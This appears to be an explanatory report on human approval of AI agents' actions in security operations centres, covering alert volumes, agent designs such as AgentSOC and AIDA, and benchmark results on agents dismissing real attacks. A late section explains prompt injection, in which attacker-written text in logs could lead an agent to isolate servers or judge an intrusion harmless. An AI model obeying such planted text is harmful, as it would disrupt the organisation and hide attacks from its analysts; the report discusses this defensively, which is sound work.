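# Human approval of AI-proposed actions in security operations

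## What a security operations centre does and where approval fits

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them, along with its tools. Some organisations run their own, and others pay an outside firm for all or part of the work. In the past few years, these teams have started using AI agents, which are language models that choose and call software tools over several steps to reach a goal. An agent can collect the records around a suspicious login, write up what happened and propose a response, such as locking the account. Some agents can also lock the account themselves. If the organisation requires human approval, a person must agree before the action runs.

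It is hard to say how common agents are. For *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) surveyed 444 security staff on behalf of the SANS Institute, a training organisation. 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had those tools in a defined workflow. The question covered every kind of AI tool, so the share using agents could be much lower.

### From log to report

Computers keep logs, which are records of each login, each program that starts and each connection to another machine. Nobody could read them all, so SOCs run detection rules over them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) describes a detection rule as a standing query that compares every new record with a pattern and raises an alert when one matches. One of its examples fires when somebody uses certutil, a Windows utility, to encode a file as text. Intruders do this to smuggle data out, but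 administrators sometimes do it for ordinary reasons.

The most important tools here are SIEMs (security information and event management systems) and endpoint detection and response software. A SIEM gathers logs from across the network into one place and runs the rules there. Endpoint detection and response software runs on individual laptops and servers, monitors their programs, and can cut a machine off from the network. In Crowley's survey, 86% of respondents said that endpoint alerts trigger a response from their team, 78% said the same of SIEM alerts, and 77% said the same of reports from users.

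An analyst then triages the alert, deciding whether it is real and urgent, and closes it if it isn't. Junior analysts usually do the triage and pass anything worrying to a second tier, who investigate in depth; the most experienced staff handle major incidents and look for intruders that no rule has caught (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025, *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*). Investigating means finding out what else the suspicious account or machine did. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automating that work, puts the time for one high-severity alert at 10 to 20 minutes, based on a user study.

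If the attack is real, the team contains it, for example by isolating a machine, then removes the intruder, restores the affected systems and reports the attack to management and, where required, to a regulator. The US standards agency's guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an incident as something that actually or imminently jeopardises information or systems, or that breaks the law or security policy. An alert is only a sign that there may be an incident.

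The stages run at very different speeds. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed a November 2021 break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. The attacker found an exposed database port at 03:42 and was downloading files to the server at 03:44. From there the attacker scanned other machines and tried to guess their passwords, which set off more than a thousand alerts. Analysts cut access to and from the server, and on 23 December they were restoring an image of it for forensic work. Of 227 successful attacks over twenty years, the centre detected about two thirds on the day they happened, but the investigations took 53 days on average.

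### Fixed playbooks and agents

Some of the response has been automatic for years. A SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response) runs playbooks, which are fixed if-then procedures. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) lists quarantining a system, blocking traffic and revoking credentials among the steps a playbook can take. It also warns that a badly configured platform may treat ordinary behaviour as an attack, isolate the systems involved and so disrupt services. In *Testing SOAR Tools in Use*, the first hands-on user study of these products, 24 participants tried six of them. The tools made participants more efficient but may have made their tickets less accurate and complete.

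A playbook's author fixes the steps in advance, whereas an agent works them out as it goes. *AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) presents a design in which a language model proposes several explanations for a group of alerts. A second component checks each explanation against a map of the network and drops the impossible ones, and a third ranks the possible responses. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that testing in working SOCs has mostly lagged behind designs like this.

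A manager can read a whole playbook and approve it before anyone switches it on, but can't do the same for an agent, which chooses its steps as it works. The organisation has to approve each of the agent's actions as it comes up, or approve classes of action beforehand, such as actions on ordinary accounts but not on administrators' accounts.

### How many alerts, and how many are false

The best measurement comes from the same supercomputing centre, where Yang and colleagues counted 115.6 million alerts between April 2018 and July 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day for a team of nine. About 0.01% of the alerts came from successful attacks and at least 27% from failed ones. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule matched what its author intended but the activity had an ordinary explanation.

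The false-positive rate therefore depends heavily on which alerts count as false. If every alert without a successful attack behind it is false, the rate is 99.99%. If an alert is false only when the tool wrongly matched harmless activity, the rate is at most about 24%, since failed attacks and benign triggers are both correct matches. The same problem appears in *ADR* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring a company's own AI agents. Analysts in that study labelled 34% of the alerts that reached them true, 17% true but harmless, and 49% false.

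Yang and colleagues say that their data are biased. The data come from one research facility with an unusually open network and cover only network alerts. Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not be detected from these alerts, and an approval step does nothing about an attack that never raises an alert.

Most of the figures in circulation are much weaker than this. *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, so it is a study of staff perceptions. Its main finding was that most supposed false positives are benign triggers. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless gives a false-positive rate of "up to 99%" as a general statistic, alongside a figure of 4,484 alerts a day, 67% of them ignored. Roy and Singh cite surveys for "over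 100,000 alerts per day".

Many such numbers come from vendors. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) covers a Ponemon Institute survey commissioned by Crogl, which sells AI for SOCs. The survey found that the average organisation gets 4,330 alerts a day and that the seven staff responsible investigate 37% of them. That would be about 229 alerts per person per day, or roughly two minutes each in an eight-hour shift, which is hard to reconcile with *SherAgent*'s 10 to 20 minutes unless "investigate" often means a quick look. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) starts from "upwards of 3,000" alerts a day. The vendor TandemTrace sponsored that paper, and its publisher, SANS, promotes it with the calculation that 4,500 alerts at ten minutes each would need nearly 94 analysts. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a person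 opens every alert.

The burden is still real, as false positives were security teams' leading operational complaint in the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025). Even so, "4,000 alerts a day, mostly ignored" is a poor basis for deciding how much to hand over to an agent.

### A stolen password and six possible actions

Suppose an attacker tricks a finance clerk into typing her password into a fake login page. The attacker uses it to log in to her work laptop remotely, from a city where she has never worked. Twenty minutes later the laptop connects to the server that holds the payroll database, which she has never opened. Both steps raise alerts. (Roy and Singh demonstrated their system on a very similar case.) The same activity could be innocent if the clerk is travelling and her manager has asked her to cover payroll for a colleague.

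Whoever handles the alerts, analyst or agent, has six actions to consider.

| Action | What a mistake costs | Can the team undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up more evidence | A few minutes, during which a real attacker keeps working | There is nothing to undo, but the minutes are gone |
| Close the alert | The attacker keeps the access, and probably nobody looks again | The team can reopen it if something gives them a reason to; stolen data stays stolen |
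| Lock the account | The clerk can't work until someone unlocks it | Yes, usually in minutes |
| Isolate the laptop | The clerk loses the use of her machine and perhaps some unsaved work | Yes, usually in minutes |
| Isolate the server | Payroll stops, along with anything else that depends on the database | They can reconnect it, but not take back late payments |
| Notify an authority | A false report brings needless scrutiny; a late one may miss a legal deadline | They can send a correction, but the authority has already read the report |

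The target matters as much as the type of action. Locking the clerk's account is a nuisance, but locking the account that runs the payroll software could do as much damage as isolating the server. Roy and Singh try to account for this by scoring each action as 0.7 times its containment value minus 0.3 times its business impact. In their demonstration, isolating the workstation scores 0.599 (containment 0.92, impact 0.15) and disabling the user's account scores 0.498 (containment 0.84, impact 0.30). The weights are adjustable and the demonstration used a synthetic 50-node network, so the scores illustrate the method but don't settle which action is better.

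Failing to act can do far more harm than wrongly isolating a laptop. In March 2023, an employee of Capita, a British outsourcing company, downloaded a malicious file. *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), published by Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes what followed. A high-priority alert appeared within ten minutes and some automated action followed at once, but Capita took 58 hours to quarantine the device, against a target response time of one hour. The attacker went on to take nearly a terabyte of data and deploy ransomware. The ICO found that the SOC was understaffed. Staff also failed to classify and escalate the alert properly, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Fines Capita £14 Million Over 2023 Data Breach*, so the delay was not simply a matter of waiting for approval.

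### In, on and out of the loop

The organisation can give people one of three roles in each action, such as locking the clerk's account. With a human in the loop, the agent proposes the lock and the account stays open until an analyst approves. With a human on the loop, the agent locks the account immediately while an analyst watches and can reverse it. With a human out of the loop, the agent locks the account and people learn of it only when they audit the records, perhaps weeks later. Some researchers, including Mohsin and colleagues, divide this range into numbered levels.

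One agent can work under all three arrangements. It might look up evidence freely, isolate laptops under supervision, and wait for approval before acting on the payroll server. Automatic action is not new. Since 2020, a router at the NCSA has blocked the addresses behind some alerts in real time, with no human involvement.

Being on the loop is mainly useful when the team can undo the action. An analyst can lift a mistaken lock but can't take back a mistaken report to a regulator, only send a follow-up message. When the analyst is in the loop, a real attacker can keep working while the proposal waits for approval. The analyst may also just agree with the proposal, because people tend to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it (automation bias).

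### Closing an alert is also a decision

Discussions of approval usually focus on visible actions, such as account locks and device isolation. In Roy and Singh's design, responses with a high projected impact go to an analyst, and lower-risk ones proceed automatically. An earlier stage filters out repetitive and low-confidence signals, and Roy and Singh describe no approval step for this filtering. If that stage filters out the clerk's login, no analyst gets a proposal to approve or reject.

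Yet a wrong dismissal may be the worst mistake of the six. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for investigation agents, weights missed attacks more heavily than false alarms because a miss leaves the attacker inside, while a false alarm only wastes an analyst's time. That reasoning no longer holds if an agent isolates servers in response to a false alarm before a person has checked it. People also dismiss real attacks: the human baseline in *SIR-Bench* has second-tier analysts recognising 85–90% of them and dismissing the other 10–15%.

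Dismissing an alert can also affect later ones. When a rule keeps firing on harmless activity, analysts often add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alert in that circumstance. If the payroll alert kept going off for legitimate staff, someone might exclude every finance laptop, and the next stolen password would then raise no alert at the server. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced such changes through nine years of SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Where an exclusion named a file path, an attacker without special privileges could satisfy it 64.1% of the time just by choosing the right filename. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran say exclusions build up because someone is responsible for adding them when the noise starts but nobody is responsible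 for removing them later. The same reason would apply in a SOC, although a SOC may review its own rules more carefully than the maintainers of a public collection do.

A SOC cannot realistically require approval for every closure. Even at the low end of the NCSA's range, reviewing 24,000 alerts a day at one minute each would take 400 hours, or fifty people working eight-hour shifts. A SOC could require approval only for closures that involve systems as sensitive as the payroll server, and have people check a random sample of the rest afterwards.

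## AI agents that correlate alerts and draft reports for a person to approve

An agent has done most of the investigating by the time it asks for approval, and the analyst sees mainly what the agent passed on. Two designs published in April 2026 describe the steps from alert to proposal in detail. One searches the logs around a single alert and gives a verdict. The other, Roy and Singh's AgentSOC, goes on to choose a response and can carry it out.

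### From a vague alert to a verdict

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) started with an alert that reported only "Suspicious behaviour" on a web server. Their workflow calls the same language model three times with different instructions, and ordinary code runs the steps between the calls.

Before the first call to the model, the code runs a fixed query over the server's network log from Suricata, an intrusion detection tool. The resulting overview counts events and alerts and lists the detection rules that fired most and the addresses that appeared most often. The model uses this overview and the alert to plan a search. It picks up to four ready-made queries, such as one listing the addresses behind the most alerts. It may also write one database query of its own, and it must choose keywords for searching the plain-text login and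 system logs.

The code then runs the plan within limits that the model can't change. Each database query covers a set time window and returns at most five rows. The code accepts a query written by the model only if it is a single read-only query of one table.

In the second call, the model receives the alert, the overview and the search results, and writes a summary in plain language. It also lists suspicious addresses and likely attack techniques, and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. The model generates this score like the rest of its output, and nobody has calibrated it against real outcomes.

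In the third call, the model gives a verdict based only on the summary, so it can't recover anything the summary left out. It can answer malicious, benign or uncertain, or send the case through the loop again for more investigation. The code saves the verdict to a file, along with suggested next steps such as resetting a password. The workflow takes no action on the server, so whoever reads the file decides what to do next.

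### 800 runs on two sets of logs

For the test, Eilertsen and colleagues used two half-hour stretches of logs from a research dataset. In one, an attacker was scanning the web server, guessing passwords and trying to get in. The other came from the same server when there was no attack. They ran four models 100 times on each set. All four were small and cheap, and 100 runs of either paid model cost less than $10.

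| Model | Attack logs: malicious / uncertain / benign | Harmless logs: benign / uncertain / malicious |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 / 2 / 3 | 85 / 14 / 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 / 6 / 0 | 89 / 10 / 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 / 15 / 4 | 52 / 48 / 0 |

Across all four models, the verdict was right in about 93% of the attack runs but only 57% of the harmless ones. Nearly all the remaining verdicts were "uncertain". Seven of the 400 attack runs ended in a "benign" verdict, which is the error that matters most if a SOC closes benign alerts automatically.

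The researchers also ran a baseline in which the model gave a verdict from the alert and the overview alone, without searching. No model called the attack malicious in any run. Eilertsen and colleagues write that all the models called it benign, but their own figures show that only Gemma did so every time. GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs, Claude in 99 and Qwen in 65. This difference matters to a SOC because an uncertain alert would normally go to an analyst.

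GPT-5-mini caught the attack every time but never cleared the harmless logs, even though it asked for a second round of searching in 98 of the 100 runs. A SOC using it this way would still need an analyst for every harmless alert. The model did separate the two sets of logs perfectly, so a looser threshold for "benign" might have fixed the problem, but two sets are too few to tell.

The test's main weakness is that its 800 runs cover only two cases, while *SIR-Bench* has 794. Repeating a run shows how consistent a model is, not how it would do on a different attack. Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledge that they used one attack scenario and a made-up alert, and they call the workflow a proof of concept. The attack was also noisy, with 286 failed logins for a single user, whereas whoever stole the finance clerk's password would have logged in on the first try.

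### AgentSOC: from several alerts to a ranked response

AgentSOC is more ambitious. It combines related alerts into one incident, tries to anticipate the attacker's next moves, and picks a response.

| Stage | Input | Tools | Output | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine alerts | Alerts from the SIEM, endpoint tools and other sources | Filters, plus records of machines, users and privileges | One incident record | Software |
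| Propose explanations | The incident record | A language model and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques | Several explanations, each with a confidence score | The language model |
| Check feasibility | The explanations | A map of the network and of who can reach what | The explanations that the map allows | Software |
| Score responses | The remaining explanations and possible responses | A weighted formula | A ranked list of responses | The formula, with weights that the organisation sets |
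| Build a plan | The top responses | Impact thresholds and compliance rules | A response plan of several steps | An analyst if the projected impact is high, otherwise software |
| Carry it out | The plan | SOAR, endpoint and account-management tools | A rehearsal that changes nothing, then the real action | Software, if preset conditions hold |

After a real action, the system monitors the network to see whether the action worked, and updates its records for the next incident.

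In the demonstration, which resembles the clerk's case, the language model proposed three explanations, with confidence scores of 0.74 for somebody misusing the account to move between machines, 0.52 for abuse of the network's login tickets, and 0.21 for a harmless misconfiguration. The scores add up to 1.47, so they can't be the probabilities of three competing explanations.

The feasibility check then rejected the harmless explanation because the records showed no service or task associated with the user. This looks like the weakest step in the design. If the clerk's manager had phoned to ask her to cover payroll, the network map would not show the call. The check kept the account-misuse explanation because a network path existed and the user's group had the necessary access, but the same path and access would let the real clerk in too. Checking feasibility is a sensible way to catch a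 language model inventing impossible attacks, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a possible attack happened.

### What the score leaves out

The formula described earlier ranked isolating the workstation first and disabling the account second. Monitoring alone scored far lower, at 0.105. The weights made little difference to this order. Isolation had a higher containment value and a lower impact than disabling the account, so it would rank higher under any positive weights. Monitoring would overtake isolation only if the organisation weighted business impact more than five times as heavily as containment. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on the values assigned to each action, and Roy and Singh say that their impact values came from simplified rules of thumb.

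The formula also has no term for the chance that the alert is false. If containment is worth something only when there really is an attack, its value should be multiplied by the probability of an attack. Isolating the workstation then still beats monitoring as long as that probability is above about 8%, so the omission hardly matters in that case. It could matter a great deal for the payroll server. If isolating the server had a containment value and an impact of 0.9 each (invented numbers), the probability would have to be above about 51% for isolation to beat monitoring. An analyst deciding about the server needs to know how likely the harmless explanation is, but AgentSOC has already discarded that explanation by this stage.

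Roy and Singh used 5,000 login events from Los Alamos National Laboratory, but they worked through only one incident and only simulated the responses. The cycle took about half a second, nearly all of it spent on the language model. They didn't measure how often the system reached the right conclusion, so they have very little evidence for their statement that it makes triage more consistent.

It's also unclear how much they expect people to approve. They write that the ranking doesn't remove the need for human approval, but also that the system can complete its cycle without anyone intervening. They give no threshold for "high impact", and isolating the workstation had an impact of only 0.15, so the demonstration doesn't show whether an analyst would have had to approve it.

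### When a claim has a link and is still wrong

Both designs give reasons for their conclusions, but neither links each sentence of a report to the record that supports it. Cognitive SOC, a 2025 design by Sheikhi, Kostakos and Lovén, tries to do this. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes it as a multi-agent design that links its account of an incident to evidence. *CORTEX* (2025) also divides the work among agents. One chooses how to investigate, others fetch evidence, and another weighs it.

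Links are useful because an analyst can click on one and check the record, but the record may not support the sentence that links to it. Two sentences about the clerk, "her account logged in from another city" and "an attacker logged in from another city", could both link to the same login record, which supports only the first. *Evidence-First Retrieval Augmented Generation with Claim Repair for Security Operations Center Workflows* (2026) addresses this problem in tools that fetch records before the model writes. These tools can still produce confident claims that the records barely support.

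The output that Eilertsen and colleagues published contains a subtler example. The model's verdict, "malicious", was correct, but the model also reported 286 failed logins from the address 127.0.0.1 and listed that address as a sign of compromise. The count may be accurate, but a computer uses 127.0.0.1 to refer to itself, so the address doesn't show where the attacker was. An analyst who approved a block on it wouldn't have kept anybody out and might have broken something on the server.

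Omissions are harder to catch because links can only support sentences that are in the report. If the agent never looked up the clerk's travel booking, the report will mislead the analyst even if every sentence has a good link. According to *DeepFaith* (2026), Kramer and colleagues found that incident summaries written without human involvement often left out key details and introduced errors, and that versions with a human in the loop were more reliable. *Seek and You Shall SOC* (Xu, Gondal and colleagues, 2026) also describes partial coverage as a common fault of language models in SOCs. A report's completeness therefore depends largely on how well the agent searches. In the ALERT-BENCH test in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), each system starts from one alert and must search a live SIEM for evidence before it decides.

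A second agent checking the work may help, but its check isn't independent if both agents see the same incomplete summary. Vinay (2025) warns in *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* that a mistake can spread quickly once a second agent has approved it. An early wrong guess can also lead to a badly chosen query, whose results then seem to confirm the guess.

Nie and colleagues recommend that agents keep an evidence ledger. For each claim, the ledger would record the source, the time, the tool or model that produced it, the system's confidence level, whether anyone has validated it, and which later conclusions rely on it. If the clerk's manager later confirms that the clerk is travelling, an analyst can see which parts of the report no longer hold.

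### The clerk's case on the analyst's screen

Suppose the clerk's employer runs a system like AgentSOC and has set it to require approval before isolating any machine. The system combines the login from the unfamiliar city and the connection to the payroll server into one incident. It adds that she works in finance and has never accessed this server, and that the server is critical. The language model lists a stolen password as the most likely explanation, with the alternative that she is legitimately covering for a colleague. The system uses the network map to confirm that her laptop can reach the server, and its formula ranks isolating the laptop first.

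In the published design, the harmless explanation might disappear at the feasibility check. Here the employer has changed that, so that the analyst gets to see it. The draft report and the request for approval might look like this:

| Part | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Draft report | At 14:05 the clerk's account logged in to her laptop remotely from a city where she has never worked. At 14:25 the laptop connected to the payroll server for the first time. The likeliest explanation is a stolen password. |
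| Evidence | The original login and connection records, next to the sentences that rely on them |
| Other explanation | She is travelling and covering payroll for a colleague. Her manager could confirm this. |
| Not checked | Travel bookings, which the agent can't access; whether the account is active on other machines |
| Proposed action | Isolate this one laptop for up to four hours |
| Expected effect | Cuts this laptop's connection to the payroll server. The clerk can't use the laptop. Payroll keeps running. |
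| What it won't do | Stop someone with the password from logging in elsewhere |
| Alternatives | Lock the account; isolate the laptop and lock the account; block only the connection to the payroll server; keep watching |
| How to undo it | Reconnect the laptop from the endpoint console, usually within minutes. Unsaved work may be lost. |
| If nobody answers | The request goes to the duty manager at 14:40 |

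Nie and colleagues recommend that interfaces show uncertainty, evidence, alternatives and planned actions. For a decision like this one, the analyst also needs to know how the action would affect the business and how to reverse it. The approval request should include the original records as well as the agent's account of them. Without the records, the analyst can judge only whether the report sounds plausible.

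An analyst who can only approve or reject the isolation has to reject it if they think it excessive, which leaves any real attacker connected. If the analyst can also see the alternatives, they could block just the connection to the payroll server and phone the manager. Seeing the alternatives can also help the analyst notice when a proposal doesn't go far enough. AgentSOC ranked isolating the laptop first, but that leaves the stolen password working. AgentSOC can combine several actions in one plan, although its formula scores each of them separately.

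A confidence score is a poor substitute for any of this. If nobody has checked how often the system is right when it reports 0.74, the analyst can learn very little from that score. A note such as "Her manager could confirm this" is more useful because the analyst can act on it.

The approval should cover exactly what the analyst saw. If the agent later finds that the account under investigation is also active on the payroll server and proposes isolating that server, it needs to send a new request. Approving the isolation doesn't approve the draft report, and somebody still has to decide separately whether the law requires the company to notify an authority.

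### Why the agent that reads evidence shouldn't be able to act

Attackers write some of the evidence in an investigation, such as the text of a phishing email. Logs also contain much of what they type into a login box or request from a web server. An analyst knows to treat that text as evidence, but a language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text and can mistake one for the other. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call this failure "instruction boundary collapse". Deliberately exploiting it is called prompt injection.

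An attacker who plants text in the payroll server's logs could, in principle, lead the agent reading them to shut payroll down if the agent can also isolate the server. With read-only access, the agent could still produce a bad report because of that text, but it could not act on the report.

The system has to use permissions to prevent the agent from acting, because an attacker's text might override the model's instructions. In the workflow by Eilertsen and colleagues, the code that runs the queries enforces the limits. Vinay likewise notes that an agent can't disable a firewall rule if its permitted tools don't include that action. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a prototype triage agent with a governance layer that restricts it to read-only access and logs every decision. The agent classified every alert in its test correctly, but the test had only six alerts,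 all synthetic. The rule-based system it outperformed had a recall of 0.75, which in a test this small means it missed one alert.

A separate program can then hold the permissions needed to act. It needs only a short list of allowed actions, the name of the target and proof that an analyst approved the action, so it doesn't have to read emails or logs.

AgentSOC separates its execution stage from the stages that read the alerts, but it carries out lower-impact plans without a person's approval. For those plans, the separation achieves little. Text that misled the language model could still cause AgentSOC to isolate a laptop, though the network map and the impact thresholds would limit the damage.

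The same goes for closing alerts, at least for systems like the payroll server. A read-only agent should be able to recommend closing an alert but not close it, because an attacker may only need the agent to conclude that the login was harmless.

This separation doesn't protect the analyst, who may be reading a report by a model that the attacker has misled. Showing the original records on the same screen helps the analyst check the agent's account, but checking takes time and some suspicion. Researchers have rarely tested how agents handle hostile text. Of the 100 papers that Nie and colleagues reviewed, six measured resistance to prompt injection and five measured whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope. Eilertsen and colleagues list prompt injection among the problems they have yet to address.

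## How many real attacks the agents dismiss before anyone is asked

The clerk's employer gets an approval request only if the agent has already judged her login suspicious. The share of real attacks that agents dismiss therefore limits how much an approval step can help.

The most direct evidence comes from ALERT-BENCH, the live-SIEM test that *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduced in October 2026. In this test, the agent searches for evidence, then either escalates the alert to an analyst or dismisses it.

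The researchers used a public set of logs that marks which events belonged to an attack. They replayed four days of these logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts. Of these, 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless. Most of the attack alerts came from scanning, with 126 from a search for hidden directories on a web server and 94 from a search for weaknesses in WordPress, which is software for running websites. Only two came from the attacker gaining higher privileges on a machine. The most common harmless alert, with 433 examples, was a successful login to the mail server.

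### Five ways of investigating

The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's work. All five used the same search tools and the same model, GPT-4.1 from April 2025.

| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts dismissed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each one in light of the last result | 116 | 15 |
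| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its decision | 158 | 69 |

(Several of these counts are calculations from the published rates and totals.)

The simplest approach did best, but it still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. It also used the fewest tokens (fragments of text), about 5,000 per alert. Chain-of-Verification used more than 33,000 per alert and dismissed 70.2% of the attack alerts.

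These are percentages of alerts, not of attacks. All 225 attack alerts came from one campaign, and Direct-Prompt escalated 134 of them, so an analyst would have heard about the campaign anyway. The agent has fewer chances to escalate an attack that raises fewer alerts, such as the clerk's case, which raised only two. If Direct-Prompt's mistakes were independent, it would dismiss both about 16% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because whatever led it to dismiss the first alert could easily apply to the second.

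### Empty searches and second looks

The researchers kept a transcript of every investigation, so they could compare what each agent found with what it decided. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong username. In the clerk's case, an agent might search for failed logins, find none because the attacker had the right password, and close the alert. The habit of closing alerts after empty searches is easy to overlook because it usually gives the right answer. Across the five approaches, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts without finding any records, of which 937 were harmless and 211 were attacks.

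Some of those attack alerts may have been harder, so the comparison doesn't prove that empty searches caused the mistakes. But Eilertsen and colleagues also ran a baseline without searching, and it never recognised the attack, which supports that explanation.

Having the model review its own decisions introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions at the review stage, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and introduced 132. When they made errors, Self-Refine mostly escalated harmless alerts, while Chain-of-Verification mostly dismissed attacks it had already caught. In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had found no new records and had only reinterpreted the ones it had.

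An analyst has good reason to look harder before closing an alert than before escalating it, because someone else will check an escalated alert. The agents ran about the same number of searches before either decision. With four of the five approaches, they found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one.

### AIDA

The same researchers then built AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), which assigns three jobs to separate language model calls. The Strategist chooses up to five searches. Ordinary code runs them and records every result, including empty ones, in a ledger that nobody can overwrite. The Strategist must then commit to a thesis, which is a verdict with the records that support it.

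The Adversary receives the thesis and the records, but not the reasoning behind the thesis. It looks for claims that the records don't support and for missing evidence that could change the verdict. The Judge weighs the thesis against the challenge and either decides or orders another round, with a maximum of three. The Judge needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert. It can dismiss one if it has evidence of an innocent explanation or if the investigation was complete enough to justify closing the alert, so an empty search isn't enough by itself.

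In one case, a user logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist called this an attack, with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary objected that all seven logins had succeeded from one internal address, as happens when a mail program reconnects. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

On the full set of alerts, AIDA did far better than the other five approaches:

| Measure | Meaning | AIDA's result |
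|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of attack alerts that it escalates | 218 / 225 = 0.969 |
| False-negative rate | Share of attack alerts that it dismisses | 7 / 225 = 3.1% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless alerts that it escalates | 12 / 1,022 = 1.2% |
| Precision | Share of escalated alerts that are attacks | 218 / 230 = 0.948 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.958 |

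F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Direct-Prompt scored 0.744.

The Adversary and the Judge did not catch the extra attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had proposed escalating. It never reversed the Strategist's dismissal of an attack, and it never ordered a second round. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, the same number as the full system. Adding the other two roles reduced false alarms from five to one but used more than five times as many tokens.

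The improvement in recall must therefore come from how the Strategist investigates. The researchers instructed it that dismissal is the riskier decision, that it should try other searches when the first ones find little, and that for scanning, the text of the alert may be the only evidence there is. The last point suits this benchmark very well, since nearly all of its attack alerts came from scanning. The researchers had refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario.

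They then ran AIDA unchanged on a second scenario from the same dataset, one that included password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms, so the instructions also worked on a scenario other than the first. They may still not work on another organisation's alerts.

The first scenario is also easier than it looks, because two detection rules for web-server errors raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated alerts from those two rules and closed everything else would have beaten AIDA, with five missed alerts and no false alarms. Nobody could have chosen that filter without knowing which alerts were attacks, and on most networks such errors are often harmless. A recall of 0.969 on these alerts is little evidence of how well AIDA would detect the use of stolen passwords. AIDA missed one of the two privilege-escalation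 alerts, which an analyst would probably have wanted to see more than any of the scanning alerts.

The choice of model also matters a lot. When open models replaced GPT-4.1, AIDA's F1 ranged from 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B. The researchers didn't rerun the five simpler approaches on a newer model, so 40.4% may be too pessimistic for an agent a SOC would buy today.

### Ten thousand alerts, fifty of them real

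In the benchmark, 18% of the alerts come from an attack. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, successful attacks accounted for about 0.01% of alerts. Suppose a SOC gets 10,000 alerts a day, of which 50 (0.5%) are real. An agent with Direct-Prompt's false-negative rate would dismiss about 20 real alerts a day, compared with about 1.6 a day, or 11 a week, at AIDA's rate.

AIDA would also escalate 1.2% of the 9,950 harmless alerts, or about 117. Analysts would receive roughly 165 alerts a day, 48 of them real. AIDA's error rate would be the same as before, but precision would fall from 95% to 29% because there would be many more harmless alerts for every real one.

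| Share of alerts that are real | Real alerts per 10,000 | Real alerts dismissed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (the benchmark) | 1,804 | 56 | 96 | 95% |
| 1% | 100 | 3 | 116 | 45% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 1.6 | 117 | 29% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.03 | 117 | 0.8% |

In the second scenario, where 5.9% of the alerts came from attacks, the same calculation predicts 84% precision. AIDA's actual precision was 90.5%, although it escalated only 21 alerts.

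The false-positive rate is uncertain because it is based on only 12 mistakes. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.0%, or 67 to 203 false alarms a day. Four detection rules raised 98% of the benchmark's harmless alerts, so the rate could be higher on a network with more varied activity.

Even so, this would be a good trade for many SOCs. At 10 to 20 minutes per alert, 165 alerts would occupy three to seven analysts, and running AIDA on all 10,000 would cost about $1,090 a day at the researchers' prices. People would not have to read the rest, but AIDA would dismiss 11 real alerts a week.

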